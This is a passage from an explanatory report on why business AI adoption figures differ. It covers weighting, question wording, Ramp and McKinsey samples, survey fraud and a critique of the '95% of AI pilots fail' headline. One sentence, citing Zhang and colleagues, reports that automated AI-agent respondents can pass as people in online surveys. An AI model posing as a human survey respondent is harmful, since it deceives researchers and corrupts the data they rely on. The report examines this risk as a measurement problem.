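0.266 × 17 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 ≈ 30.3%

The same firms with the same behaviour produce an adoption rate of about 18% if each firm counts equally, or about 30% if firms are weighted by employment. Firms with at least 250 workers contribute 0.3 percentage points to the equal-weighted rate and 20.8 points to the employment-weighted rate. The assumed rates have little effect on the employment-weighted result. For example, raising the assumed rate of 25% to 30% adds only 0.4 points.

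In their working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the Census researchers used their own detailed data to calculate both rates for November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The 32% is slightly higher than the result above, probably because the table treats all firms with 250 or more workers alike. A company with 100,000 workers is more likely to use AI than one with 300, and it also counts for far more in the weighted rate. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the researchers found rates of 50% to 60%.

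Firm-weighted rates also obscured high adoption among large firms in earlier data. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the Census Bureau's 2018 survey of 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6% of the firms used any of the five AI-related technologies measured, but most very large firms used at least one.

However, weighting explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the BTOS and SBU rates. It raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the SBU's 78%.

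The SBU's own unweighted figure leads to a similar conclusion. Allen mentions in a footnote that 69.4% of the firms in the SBU sample used AI when each counted equally. The sample contains many more large firms than the population does, so some of that high rate comes from firm size. But if firms of each size in the SBU had used AI at the rates in the table, the result would have been

0.382 × 17 + 0.149 × 25 + 0.195 × 32 + 0.274 × 37 ≈ 26.6%.

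The actual rate was more than twice as high. Allen may therefore have overstated the importance of sampling and units, at least for firm size. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the questions, and part may come from the kind of company whose executives agree to answer a monthly central bank survey.

Summaries can leave out how a survey figure was weighted. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, covers the same questions in four countries, with nearly 6,000 executives. It describes the American 78% as a share of businesses, whereas Allen describes it as an employment-weighted rate. The 69.4% figure is not the share of American businesses either, because only 38% of SBU responses came from firms with fewer than 50 workers, which make up 95% of all firms.

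Two figures can also match by accident. The Census researchers found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. The RPS figure for workers who use generative AI is also 41%, but the Census figure should be clearly higher because it counts everyone at a firm where any workers use AI, including those who don't. The match suggests that one of the surveys is inaccurate. Businesses may not know about all of their employees' AI use, or the people who answer the RPS may use more AI than other workers do.

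### McKinsey's global survey

McKinsey's 88% came from the 2025 edition of its survey. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, that edition had 1,993 participants in 105 countries. The latest edition, which Tinkoff and colleagues published in August 2026, had 1,719 participants in 97 countries. It put the share of participants whose organisations regularly use AI at 89%.

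The survey has no clearly defined population. McKinsey says in its method note that the participants represent "the full range of regions, industries, company sizes, functional specialties, and tenures". A sample can cover the full range without including each group in the right proportion. Of the participants, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but such organisations are a tiny fraction of all firms, since fewer than 1% of American firms have even 250 workers.

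Most of the participants were also senior. McKinsey broke down one question by role, for the 1,490 participants who used AI in their own work. Of these, 654 were chief executives or held another "chief" post, 424 were other executives or senior managers, 217 were midlevel managers and 195 had no management role. Almost three quarters were in the top two groups. The breakdown also shows that at least 87% of all participants used AI in their own jobs, about twice the share of American workers who said in the RPS that they used generative AI in theirs. Executives may be well placed to know what their companies do with AI, but these executives were probably unusually interested in the subject.

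McKinsey publishes no response rate and does not explain in its method note how it found the participants. It invites visitors to its survey page to "Participate in our research", so some participants may be readers who volunteered. The 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026 make up about a third of the latest sample, which suggests that McKinsey invites many of the same people each year. If McKinsey recruits in these ways, it is using a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

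McKinsey does weight the answers, but by country. Each participant's answer counts according to the country's contribution to world GDP, which McKinsey uses to adjust for differences in response rates. Suppose that 50 participants come from each of two countries, that 95% of them use AI in the first and 75% in the second, and that the first economy is three times as large. The unweighted rate is 85%, and the weighted rate is

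0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 = 90%.

Weighting responses by each country's GDP prevents a small country with many eager participants from dominating the result. It does not correct for company size, seniority or interest in AI, which probably matter more here. The 89% is a GDP-weighted share of McKinsey's participants, not a share of firms or workers. Official documents that cite the survey do not always keep this distinction.

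Some of the subgroups are small. Much of McKinsey's report covers the habits of "AI high performers", a group of 92 people, and only 40 of the participants who answered one question worked in insurance. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for the first group and 15 for the second.

McKinsey's survey is more useful for comparing its own participants with each other. In 2026, 54% of those at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those at smaller ones. Official surveys also find that large firms are ahead, which makes McKinsey's result easier to believe. Changes from year to year are reasonable evidence too, provided McKinsey recruits people the same way each time.

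### Ramp's customers

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from payment records instead of questionnaires. Its software reads merchant names and individual items on receipts and bills, and Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it paid for an AI product or service. The index covers more than 85,000 firms. Ramp (2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses on its platform paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year.

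The payment data also show how much firms spend on AI, which few surveys measure well. An adoption rate counts every firm that paid for AI in the same way, but the median firm among them spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53.

However, the index covers only Ramp's customers. It usually refers to them as "businesses on Ramp", but Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) omits that qualification. The report gives 50.4% as the "share of U.S. businesses paying for AI services" in March, next to a government estimate of 18.9%.

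In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that the government figure was the faulty one because the old BTOS question confused respondents and missed AI use in areas such as finance and customer service. This criticism was largely right, and the measured rate nearly doubled to 18% after the Bureau broadened the question in November 2025. But Ramp's figure for December was 46.6%, so a gap of almost 29 points remained.

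Ramp's method should make its figure too low because, as the company acknowledges, it misses free AI tools and personal accounts that employees use for work. If Ramp's customers were typical American businesses, the share of them paying for AI should be lower than the share of all American businesses using it. Either the Census Bureau still misses more than half of the businesses that use AI, or Ramp's customers are unusual.

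The evidence suggests that Ramp's adoption rates are higher than the Census Bureau's mainly because Ramp's customers are unusual. The gap also appears within sectors, so a large number of technology customers can't fully explain it. In September, 79.9% of Ramp's customers in the information sector paid for AI, as did 73.7% in finance and 49.9% in retail. The Census Bureau's rates for the same sectors in early May were 39.7%, 33.9% and around 14%. The four months between the two sets of figures can explain only a small part of these differences.

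JPMorganChase's payments data show much lower AI adoption than Ramp's. The bank's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, which is a more generous test than Ramp's monthly one. The bank found that newer firms took up AI faster than older ones, but even its 2025 cohort had reached only 10% after six months. Ramp's rate for small businesses was 50% in September 2026. The dates and the definitions of a small business differ, but both companies count payments, so a gap this large probably comes mostly from differences between their customers. Ramp's customers chose a newer company's software to manage their spending, and they may well be quicker to buy other new software too.

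Ramp's growing customer base also makes the trend harder to interpret, because some of the change in the adoption rate may come from new customers. The index drew on more than 70,000 firms when Ramp revised it in 2026, in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and on more than 85,000 by the autumn. The same post described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". Even if the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI keeps rising by 12.1 points a year, it will take more than three and a half years to reach 100%.

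### False answers in opt-in panels

Vendor surveys often use opt-in panels, and their clients have to trust that the panel members are who they say they are. A criminal case in New Hampshire shows how that trust can fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's April 2025 press release *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* announced charges against eight people over fabricated survey data. Most of them had worked for two market research companies, Op4G and Slice, which maintained panels and sold the answers to clients.

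The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) describes the scheme in a statement of facts that Slice's chief revenue officer accepted. From 2014, the conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. They sometimes mixed the false answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". One 2020 survey was meant for adults with psoriasis or a related form of arthritis who took a particular type of drug. It offered $6 per response and called for 10,000 responses.

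Some clients had safeguards, such as discarding surveys completed too quickly or repeatedly from the same internet address, but the conspirators coached the "ants" to get around them. Fabricated work helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over six years. That does not mean 90% of the answers were false, since one job could contain both real and invented responses.

At least three of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third man pleads guilty*. *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*, from the local radio station WZID, reports at least 64 victims, including Google and several universities. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) reports that a medical journal retracted a study of young adults with cancer in June 2026 because its authors no longer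 trusted the data. It also reports that a psychologist at Northwestern University collected the data for another study again, and the main findings held up with slightly different numbers.

The plea agreement does not mention any survey about AI, and the case can't show how common such fraud is. It is still relevant because the companies had trouble finding people who met clients' requirements, and business surveys often need people who are just as hard to find. Academics had reasons to recheck their data, but a company that used a survey for one press release several years ago has little reason to do so.

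A more ordinary problem is that some panel members answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect the reward. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources, with more than 60,000 interviews in total, and found that 4% to 7% of respondents in widely used opt-in sources were bogus. These respondents tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random, so their errors did not cancel out.

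A later Pew study found more bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults that included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents claimed to use Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one trap question. The two Pew studies used different tests, so the higher figure does not prove that the problem grew.

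Mercer also measured how many respondents said yes to nearly everything. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In a 2023 Pew study with similar questions, the share was 8% among opt-in respondents but only 1% to 2% in panels recruited at random. Removing everyone who fell for a trap question reduced the 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service reduced it to 2%, but flagged nearly half of the sample. Matching people to voter records made the problem worse, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names and addresses. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, add that automated respondents can pass as people, and that the risk varies greatly between platforms.

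The effect on a statistic depends on how common the thing in question is. Suppose that 7% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully. If 20% of firms really use a certain AI tool, the survey will show

0.93 × 20 + 7 = 25.6%.

If only 2% of firms have had a certain kind of AI accident, the survey will show 8.9%, more than four times the true rate. Bogus respondents can therefore badly distort figures about rare events, but they can't explain why adoption is 18% in one survey and 78% in another.

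Pew studied the general public, and business panels may be better or worse. The people business panels look for are also rare. Suppose that 50 of a panel's 10,000 members are senior technology managers at large firms, and that 1% of the other 9,950 falsely claim to be. About 100 impostors and 50 real managers will then qualify, so two thirds of the answers will come from people who don't hold the job. A panel company can reduce the problem by checking job titles independently, for instance through work email addresses. A method note that lists respondents' job titles should therefore also explain how they were verified.

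## Checking what was asked: the wording of adoption questions

Changing a question's wording can nearly double the reported adoption rate, even when the sample and weighting stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from the BTOS, because the Census Bureau changed one phrase in its question and kept the rest.

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked each firm, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question covered the previous two weeks and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. In November 2025 the Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions".

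Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the adoption rate under the old wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The first result under the new wording, for the two weeks to 16 November, was 17.3%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultant Kent Applied.

Real growth explains little of the jump. Over the next 46 weeks, with the wording unchanged, the rate rose by 7.3 points to 24.6%, or about 0.16 points a week. At that pace, even a two-month gap between the last result under the old wording and the first under the new wording would account for only 1.4 of the roughly 7 points.

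The effect also differed between industries. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where it went from about 5% to 12%. Many manufacturers apparently used AI in the office but not on the factory floor. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's files that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. So no single multiplier can convert the old figures into new ones. Statisticians call this a series break, a change of method after which new figures cannot be compared directly with old ones.

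### The dispute over the new question

The Bureau changed the question after interviewing businesses about it, and Ramp published extracts from the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents did not see their business as producing goods or services, so they thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no, but then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management, or as a feature of software they already had.

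Ramp's economist, Kharazian, had criticised the old question for nearly a year and supported the change. He expected critics to object that the new wording would pick up "weaker" uses of AI. He answered that a large share of American work happens in the back office, and that any effect on productivity would probably start there. The Bureau's later results support him on where firms use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 52% of the businesses that used AI used it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT, while production was among the least common uses.

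The change also made it harder to measure growth in adoption. Kharazian, who supports the change, reports that an unnamed Census economist who worked on the survey opposed it because the Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track growth since 2023. For the period between 2023 and 2026, there are now two short series with nothing to join them.

A statistical office can limit such a loss by asking half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. The BTOS has a partial substitute. Its questionnaire for the winter of 2025–26, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), lists 15 business functions, including producing goods and providing services. But the list covers the previous six months instead of two weeks, so the answers cannot simply continue the old series.

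The Bureau was probably right to change the wording. The old series was consistent, but many respondents had misunderstood the question, and asking it the same way for more years would not have fixed that.

The Bureau soon had to change the wording again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was previously called AI. It also replaced the technical examples with more familiar ones, such as virtual agents for customer service.

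This time the results barely changed. Kent Applied lists 24.6% for the last round with the old name, and 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two. If the earlier growth had continued, the two new figures would have been about 24.9% and 25.2%, and the margin of error on each is around 0.6 points. The unfamiliar name may have lowered the rate and the clearer examples raised it by about as much. A simpler explanation is that the new name, unlike the November 2025 change, did not affect which uses count.

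### Why Europe's figures looked higher

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms had suggested the opposite. In June 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributed this mismatch mainly to the survey questions.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in which firms in 32 countries report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, such as speech recognition or text generation, for any business purpose. Of the EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production processes, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting. Firms can give several answers. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production.

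The economists applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The EU average for production was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States. The economists predicted from the 7% that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, close to the rate in the Netherlands. They predicted 45.4% from the October 2025 figure of 10%. Both predictions are a little below five times the starting figure, probably because the economists fitted a line to the countries' rates instead of multiplying by the average ratio.

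A month later, the Bureau's new question gave 17%. The broader wording had raised the figure by 7 points, about a fifth of the predicted 35.

The economists considered two reasons for the remaining gap. The first is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving them out of the BTOS as well makes little difference. The second, to which they give more weight, is that Eurostat lists eight specific uses of AI, and a respondent who says no to a general question may still recognise one of them. The BTOS offers some support for this, because the Bureau found higher rates in two supplements with longer lists, one of technologies and one of business functions.

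The prediction may also have been too high, because American and European firms may understand "production" differently. A law firm asked whether it uses AI in "producing goods or services" could reasonably count legal research, because legal advice is the service it produces. Eurostat's form lists "production processes" as one of several purposes, and the same firm might choose another. If so, the American 10% already includes uses that Eurostat counts under other purposes, and scaling it up counts them again.

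The prediction for October is also near or beyond the edge of the data, since only two European countries were above 7%. A pattern across countries also may not hold within one country when its statistical office rewords a question.

The analysis gives good reason to think that the old BTOS question missed a lot of AI use, and that economists who took its low rates as proof of slow adoption had weak evidence. It does not show that 34% or 45% of American firms use AI, so neither figure should be quoted as an adoption rate.

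Eurostat's latest figures show that 19.95% of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The rate was 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Rates vary widely by country, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 42% for Denmark and 5.2% for Romania.

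The same article shows how much asking about a list of technologies can raise the adoption figure. Only 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse written language, the most common single use, but 20% used at least one of the listed technologies. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), reports a similar pattern, with 10.8% of firms for the most common use and 20.2% in total.

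### Definitions, periods and frequency

The main surveys word their adoption questions differently in more than one part, as the table shows. The SBU is the survey of executives from the previous section, and the RPS is the survey of workers.

| Survey | What counts as AI | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, to October 2025 | AI, with technical examples | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | About 10% of firms |
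| BTOS, from November 2025 | AI, with technical examples | Any business function, last two weeks | 17% of firms at first |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Any of eight listed technologies | Any business purpose | 20% of firms with 10 or more employees |
| RPS, November 2025 | Generative AI, with named products | Use for one's job | 41% of workers |
| SBU, November 2025 | Any of seven listed categories | Use by the firm | 78%, employment-weighted |
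| McKinsey, 2026 | No definition published | Regular use in at least one function | 89% of respondents, GDP-weighted |

The SBU's list of seven AI categories is unusually broad. It includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with robots could count as an AI user even if nobody there uses a chatbot. For large language models alone, the rate falls from 78% to 54%.

The SBU's broad list may explain up to about half of the 46-point gap with the BTOS that weighting could not explain. The gap would have been 22 points if the SBU had counted only firms that use language models. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the firms this would exclude use other kinds of machine learning, which the Census Bureau also counts.

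A narrower term does not always give a lower rate. Generative AI is only one kind of AI, but the RPS question names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, which people recognise. Until October 2026, the main BTOS question named techniques such as "natural language processing". A shop owner who writes advertisements with ChatGPT may not think of that as using natural language processing, and could answer no to the BTOS and yes to the RPS.

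The answer also depends on whose use the question is about. In the BTOS supplement, the U.S. Census Bureau asked separately whether the business used AI and whether its employees used AI to help with tasks such as writing emails or summarising documents. The results were 18% and 23%, respectively. Some managers evidently don't regard an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business. But the question about employees covered six months and the other only two weeks, which may explain part of the difference.

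The length of the period, called the *reference period*, matters most for occasional users. Suppose that a firm uses AI once every 30 days on average, at random times. The chance that it has used AI at least once is then

- within two weeks: 1 − e^(−14/30) ≈ 37%
- within six months: 1 − e^(−180/30) ≈ 99.8%

A survey that asks about a two-week period would miss almost two thirds of such firms, while one that asks about six months or a year would count nearly all of them. If a survey asks whether a firm has *ever* used AI, a firm that tried a chatbot once and gave it up will always count as an adopter. The reported adoption rate can therefore hardly fall, even if many firms stop using AI.

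The reference period doesn't change the answer of a firm that uses AI every day. Most workers who use generative AI also seem to use it fairly regularly, since the RPS rate falls only from 41% to 35% when the question is limited to the previous week. Reference periods are therefore unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between 18% and 78%.

Frequency matters much more, since the RPS rate for daily use was only 12%. Allen also cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues that put daily use at 33%, but that is a share of workers who already use generative AI. In the RPS, daily users make up 12 / 41 ≈ 29% of that group, so the surveys nearly agree. A Gallup survey from mid-2025 put daily use of AI at 8% of workers.

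Even people who use AI regularly may not use it much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a four-country survey of executives, reported that 69% of firms "actively use AI" and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Pressure to say yes

Respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Allen thinks the direction of this bias has probably changed. When generative AI was new, companies worried about security, so staff had reason to keep quiet about using it. The pressure on senior leaders to report using AI would have come later. Surveys of executives would then have understated adoption at first and overstated it later, exaggerating its growth.

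This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and Allen calls for more research. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. This difference in expectations does not show that anyone misreported current use.

Some of the executives' other answers are evidence against a strong bias. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. People eager to impress would be unlikely to say that, or to admit using AI for only an hour and a half a week. Pressure to impress may add a few points to the adoption rate, but the broad list of technologies is a better-documented reason for the SBU's high figure.

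### Reading McKinsey's adoption question

A reader can check any adoption figure by asking a few things about the questionnaire, starting with whether the producer has published it. In its 2026 report, McKinsey prints the full question about AI agents. For the 89% adoption rate it gives only a definition, "regular use of AI in at least 1 function". That is enough to answer some of the usual questions:

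1. *What counts as AI?* Tinkoff and colleagues define AI agents but not AI. One respondent may think only of chatbots, and another may include a forecasting program from 2015.
2. *How much use is enough?* The use must be "regular", but McKinsey does not say how often that is. One function is enough, and the 2025 edition asked about 11, according to Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in *The state of AI in 2025*. That gave respondents 11 chances to remember a use.
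3. *Over what period?* The definition gives none.
4. *Whose use is it?* The definition refers to the organisation. It leaves open whether a few employees with their own chatbot accounts would count.
5. *Would a respondent be embarrassed to say no?* Possibly, since most of the participants are senior managers and nearly all of them use AI in their own work.
6. *Has the wording changed?* McKinsey has used four definitions since 2017 and draws the results as a single line. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale, and the rate was 20%. In 2018 it needed only one AI capability somewhere in its processes or products, and the rate was 47%. A footnote to the chart lists the definitions, but anyone who copies the line without the footnote will mistake part of the change in wording for growth.

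McKinsey also asks how far organisations have got with AI, which makes a stricter count possible. The lowest stage is "experimenting", which Singla and colleagues define as "any use or early testing of AI". In 2026, 22% of the respondents whose organisations used AI chose that stage, and 44% said that their organisations were at least scaling AI up. As shares of all respondents, this gives

- beyond experimenting: 0.89 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 69%
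- at least scaling up: 0.89 × 0.44 ≈ 39%

The same calculation for 2025 gives 60% and 33%. The headline rate rose only one point over the year, from 88% to 89%, because almost every respondent had already said yes. The stricter rates rose about nine and six points, so they better show how AI use among McKinsey's respondents is changing.

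## Checking the headline and the interests behind it: the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

A headline can be wrong even when all the survey answers behind it are accurate. In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before a company puts it into regular use. The figure comes from a real report, but most of the organisations in the 95% had never piloted the kind of tool in question.

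In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why companies had so little to show for investing $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI. They produced the report with Project NANDA, which develops technology for connecting AI agents and grew out of the MIT Media Lab. Because of the MIT link, many people called the report "the MIT study" and took it for academic research. The only reviewer named in the report, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its four authors.

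The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They worked from January to June 2025 and called their findings preliminary.

### Where the 95% comes from

The most important chart in the report follows general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and custom tools through three stages. A company builds or buys a custom tool for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. The last row of this table is calculated from the other rows.

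| Stage | Chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

The 95% is everyone outside the 5% in the right-hand column. It consists of three groups:

- 40% of organisations had never looked into a custom tool.
- 40% had looked into one but had not piloted it.
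- 15% had piloted one without success, or without success so far.

Only the third group had a pilot that could fail. Among the organisations that ran a pilot, 5 in 20 succeeded, or 25%.

Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that the chart doesn't make clear which group each percentage describes. The 40% for chatbots must be a share of all organisations, because Challapally and colleagues put the rate at which chatbots went from pilot to implementation at about 83%, which is close to 40 / 50. The 5% for custom tools is presumably a share of all organisations too. If it were a share of only those that had run pilots, the headline would be nearly right. Challapally and colleagues did not give the pilot-to-implementation rate for custom tools, which would have been 25%.

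The journalists did not invent the wrong reading, because the report contains several versions of the claim, each with a different denominator:

- *Organisations:* "95% of organizations are getting zero return".
- *Pilots:* "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value".
- *Tools:* "only 5% of custom enterprise AI tools reach production".
- *Large companies:* "Only 5% of enterprises have AI tools integrated in workflows at scale".

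The executive summary also reports, consistent with the chart, that 60% of organisations evaluated custom tools, 20% reached the pilot stage and 5% reached production. A journalist who read only that page would find the correct figures a few lines below the misleading ones.

### Organisations and pilots

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, also calculated the 25% and compared the headline to saying that 95% of a dating app's users have failing marriages, when most have never been on a date. This part of the critique is right, but Wiblin then describes the result as a quarter of "custom applications" succeeding, which changes the denominator again. The 25% is a share of organisations, and an organisation can run many pilots.

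If ten organisations ran five pilots each, and three of those organisations had one success each, 30% of the organisations would have succeeded but only 3 of the 50 pilots, or 6%. The headline would then be almost correct, but only by luck. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many were now in use at scale. The answers could settle the question, but the report does not include them. The claim that 95% of pilots fail is therefore unsupported, but this does not show that it is "100% wrong", as Wiblin says.

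According to the same report, tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools they built themselves. If these figures are success rates for pilots, as they appear to be, the overall rate would have to lie between 33% and 67%, far above 5%.

These two percentages may be shares of successful deployments rather than success rates. The accompanying table labels them as shares of deployments, and they add up to about 100%. Challapally and colleagues also admit that they lacked precise data on how many projects of each type companies had started, which is needed to calculate how often each type succeeds. My guess is that only three organisations had a successful custom tool, since two bought tools and one built in-house would produce exactly this split.

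In the first news story, *MIT report* in *Fortune*, Estrada (2025) changed the comparison further, writing that purchased tools succeeded about 67% of the time and internal ones "only one-third as often". That would put the success rate of internal tools at about 22%, but the report gives 33%, or half as often. Three days later, Kahn (2025) repeated the mistake in the same magazine, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

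### How few successes there may have been

The report does not give the number of organisations behind the 5%. Challapally and colleagues note that the chart draws on individual interviews and that sample sizes vary by category. If all 52 interviews counted, 5% would be 2.6 organisations. Two would be 3.8% and three would be 5.8%, so the researchers probably rounded. Every percentage in the chart is a multiple of five, which is consistent with rounding.

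If the number was three, the result is very uncertain. The simple margin-of-error formula from the first section does not work well for so few cases. It gives a range of about −1% to 12%, and a share cannot be negative. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 3/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 2% to 16%.

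The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot is even less certain. Twenty percent of 52 is about ten organisations, and with three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The 25% figure corrects the headline but is too imprecise to replace it.

Both intervals assume a random sample, but this sample consisted of organisations that had agreed to talk about their AI projects. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that such organisations may be more experimental or more cautious than others. They also say they calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but the report includes none.

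For comparison, *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), from the advisory firm ISG, reports that 31% of prioritised AI use cases were in full production, twice the share a year earlier. ISG counted use cases instead of organisations, and a use case can be in production without earning a return. Its result is compatible with the claim that 95% of pilots fail, but supports it only weakly, because almost any rate from 11% to 60% would also have been compatible.

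### What counted as success

The report defines success in two places. Under the chart, a custom tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives "have remarked" that it caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the researchers measured return on investment six months after the pilot.

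Wiblin's version of the test, a marked and sustained effect within six months, combines the two. He calls it an "insanely high" bar, and the text gives some support for this. Nobody defines "marked" or "sustained", and a tool that broke even would probably not qualify. Challapally and colleagues concede that a six-month window may be too short for complex systems and may understate their success.

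In other ways the test was lenient. A remark from a user or an executive was apparently enough to pass, and the researchers don't mention checking these remarks against company accounts. A productivity gain also counted, so Wiblin goes too far in saying that a quarter of the tools "rapidly turn a profit". The six months began after the pilot, not when the company started work on the tool. It is therefore hard to tell whether the test was too strict or too lenient overall.

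The phrase "zero return" does not follow from either definition. The 95% would include an organisation whose tool brought a small saving, and one that used only chatbots but whose staff worked faster as a result. Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who made this point in August 2025. Werbach called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

The age of the tools also matters. If the researchers did wait six months after each pilot and finished in June 2025, the successful pilots must have ended by about the start of that year. The results therefore describe attempts to use the AI models of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

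### How the story spread

Estrada's article of 18 August 2025 was headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The article counted only pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" as successful. This test is much narrower than the report's own, which a tool could pass by saving staff time.

Estrada also described the research as 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 AI projects. Only the last number matches the report. Kahn repeated all three, and according to Wiblin dozens of other outlets did too. The 150 may be the report's 153 questionnaires, rounded and mistaken for interviews, but nothing in the report corresponds to the survey of 350 employees. Estrada had interviewed Aditya Challapally, the lead author, so the numbers may have come from him or from an earlier draft. Wiblin's accusation that *Fortune* inflated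 the sample is therefore hard to prove. The online article still carried the larger numbers in June 2026.

Few readers could check the story, because NANDA asked people to fill in a form to get the report. Wiblin claims that journalists could not get it either, but at least one did. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted several passages from it the day after Estrada's article. Quoting the report did not prevent the error, because the first quotation included the sentence about 5% of pilots.

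On 19 August, Fortune (2025) led a story with the report's finding that workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. These figures never became as famous as the 95%, but the story counters another complaint in the notes to Wiblin's episode, that the report's good news about AI never made the headlines.

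A figure about generative AI spending also changed in news coverage. Companies did not yet track this spending, so the researchers asked executives how they would divide an imaginary $100. The report puts the share for sales and marketing at about 50% in some places and about 70% in another. Estrada presented the result as actual spending, writing that more than half of generative AI budgets went to sales and marketing.

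### The effect on share prices

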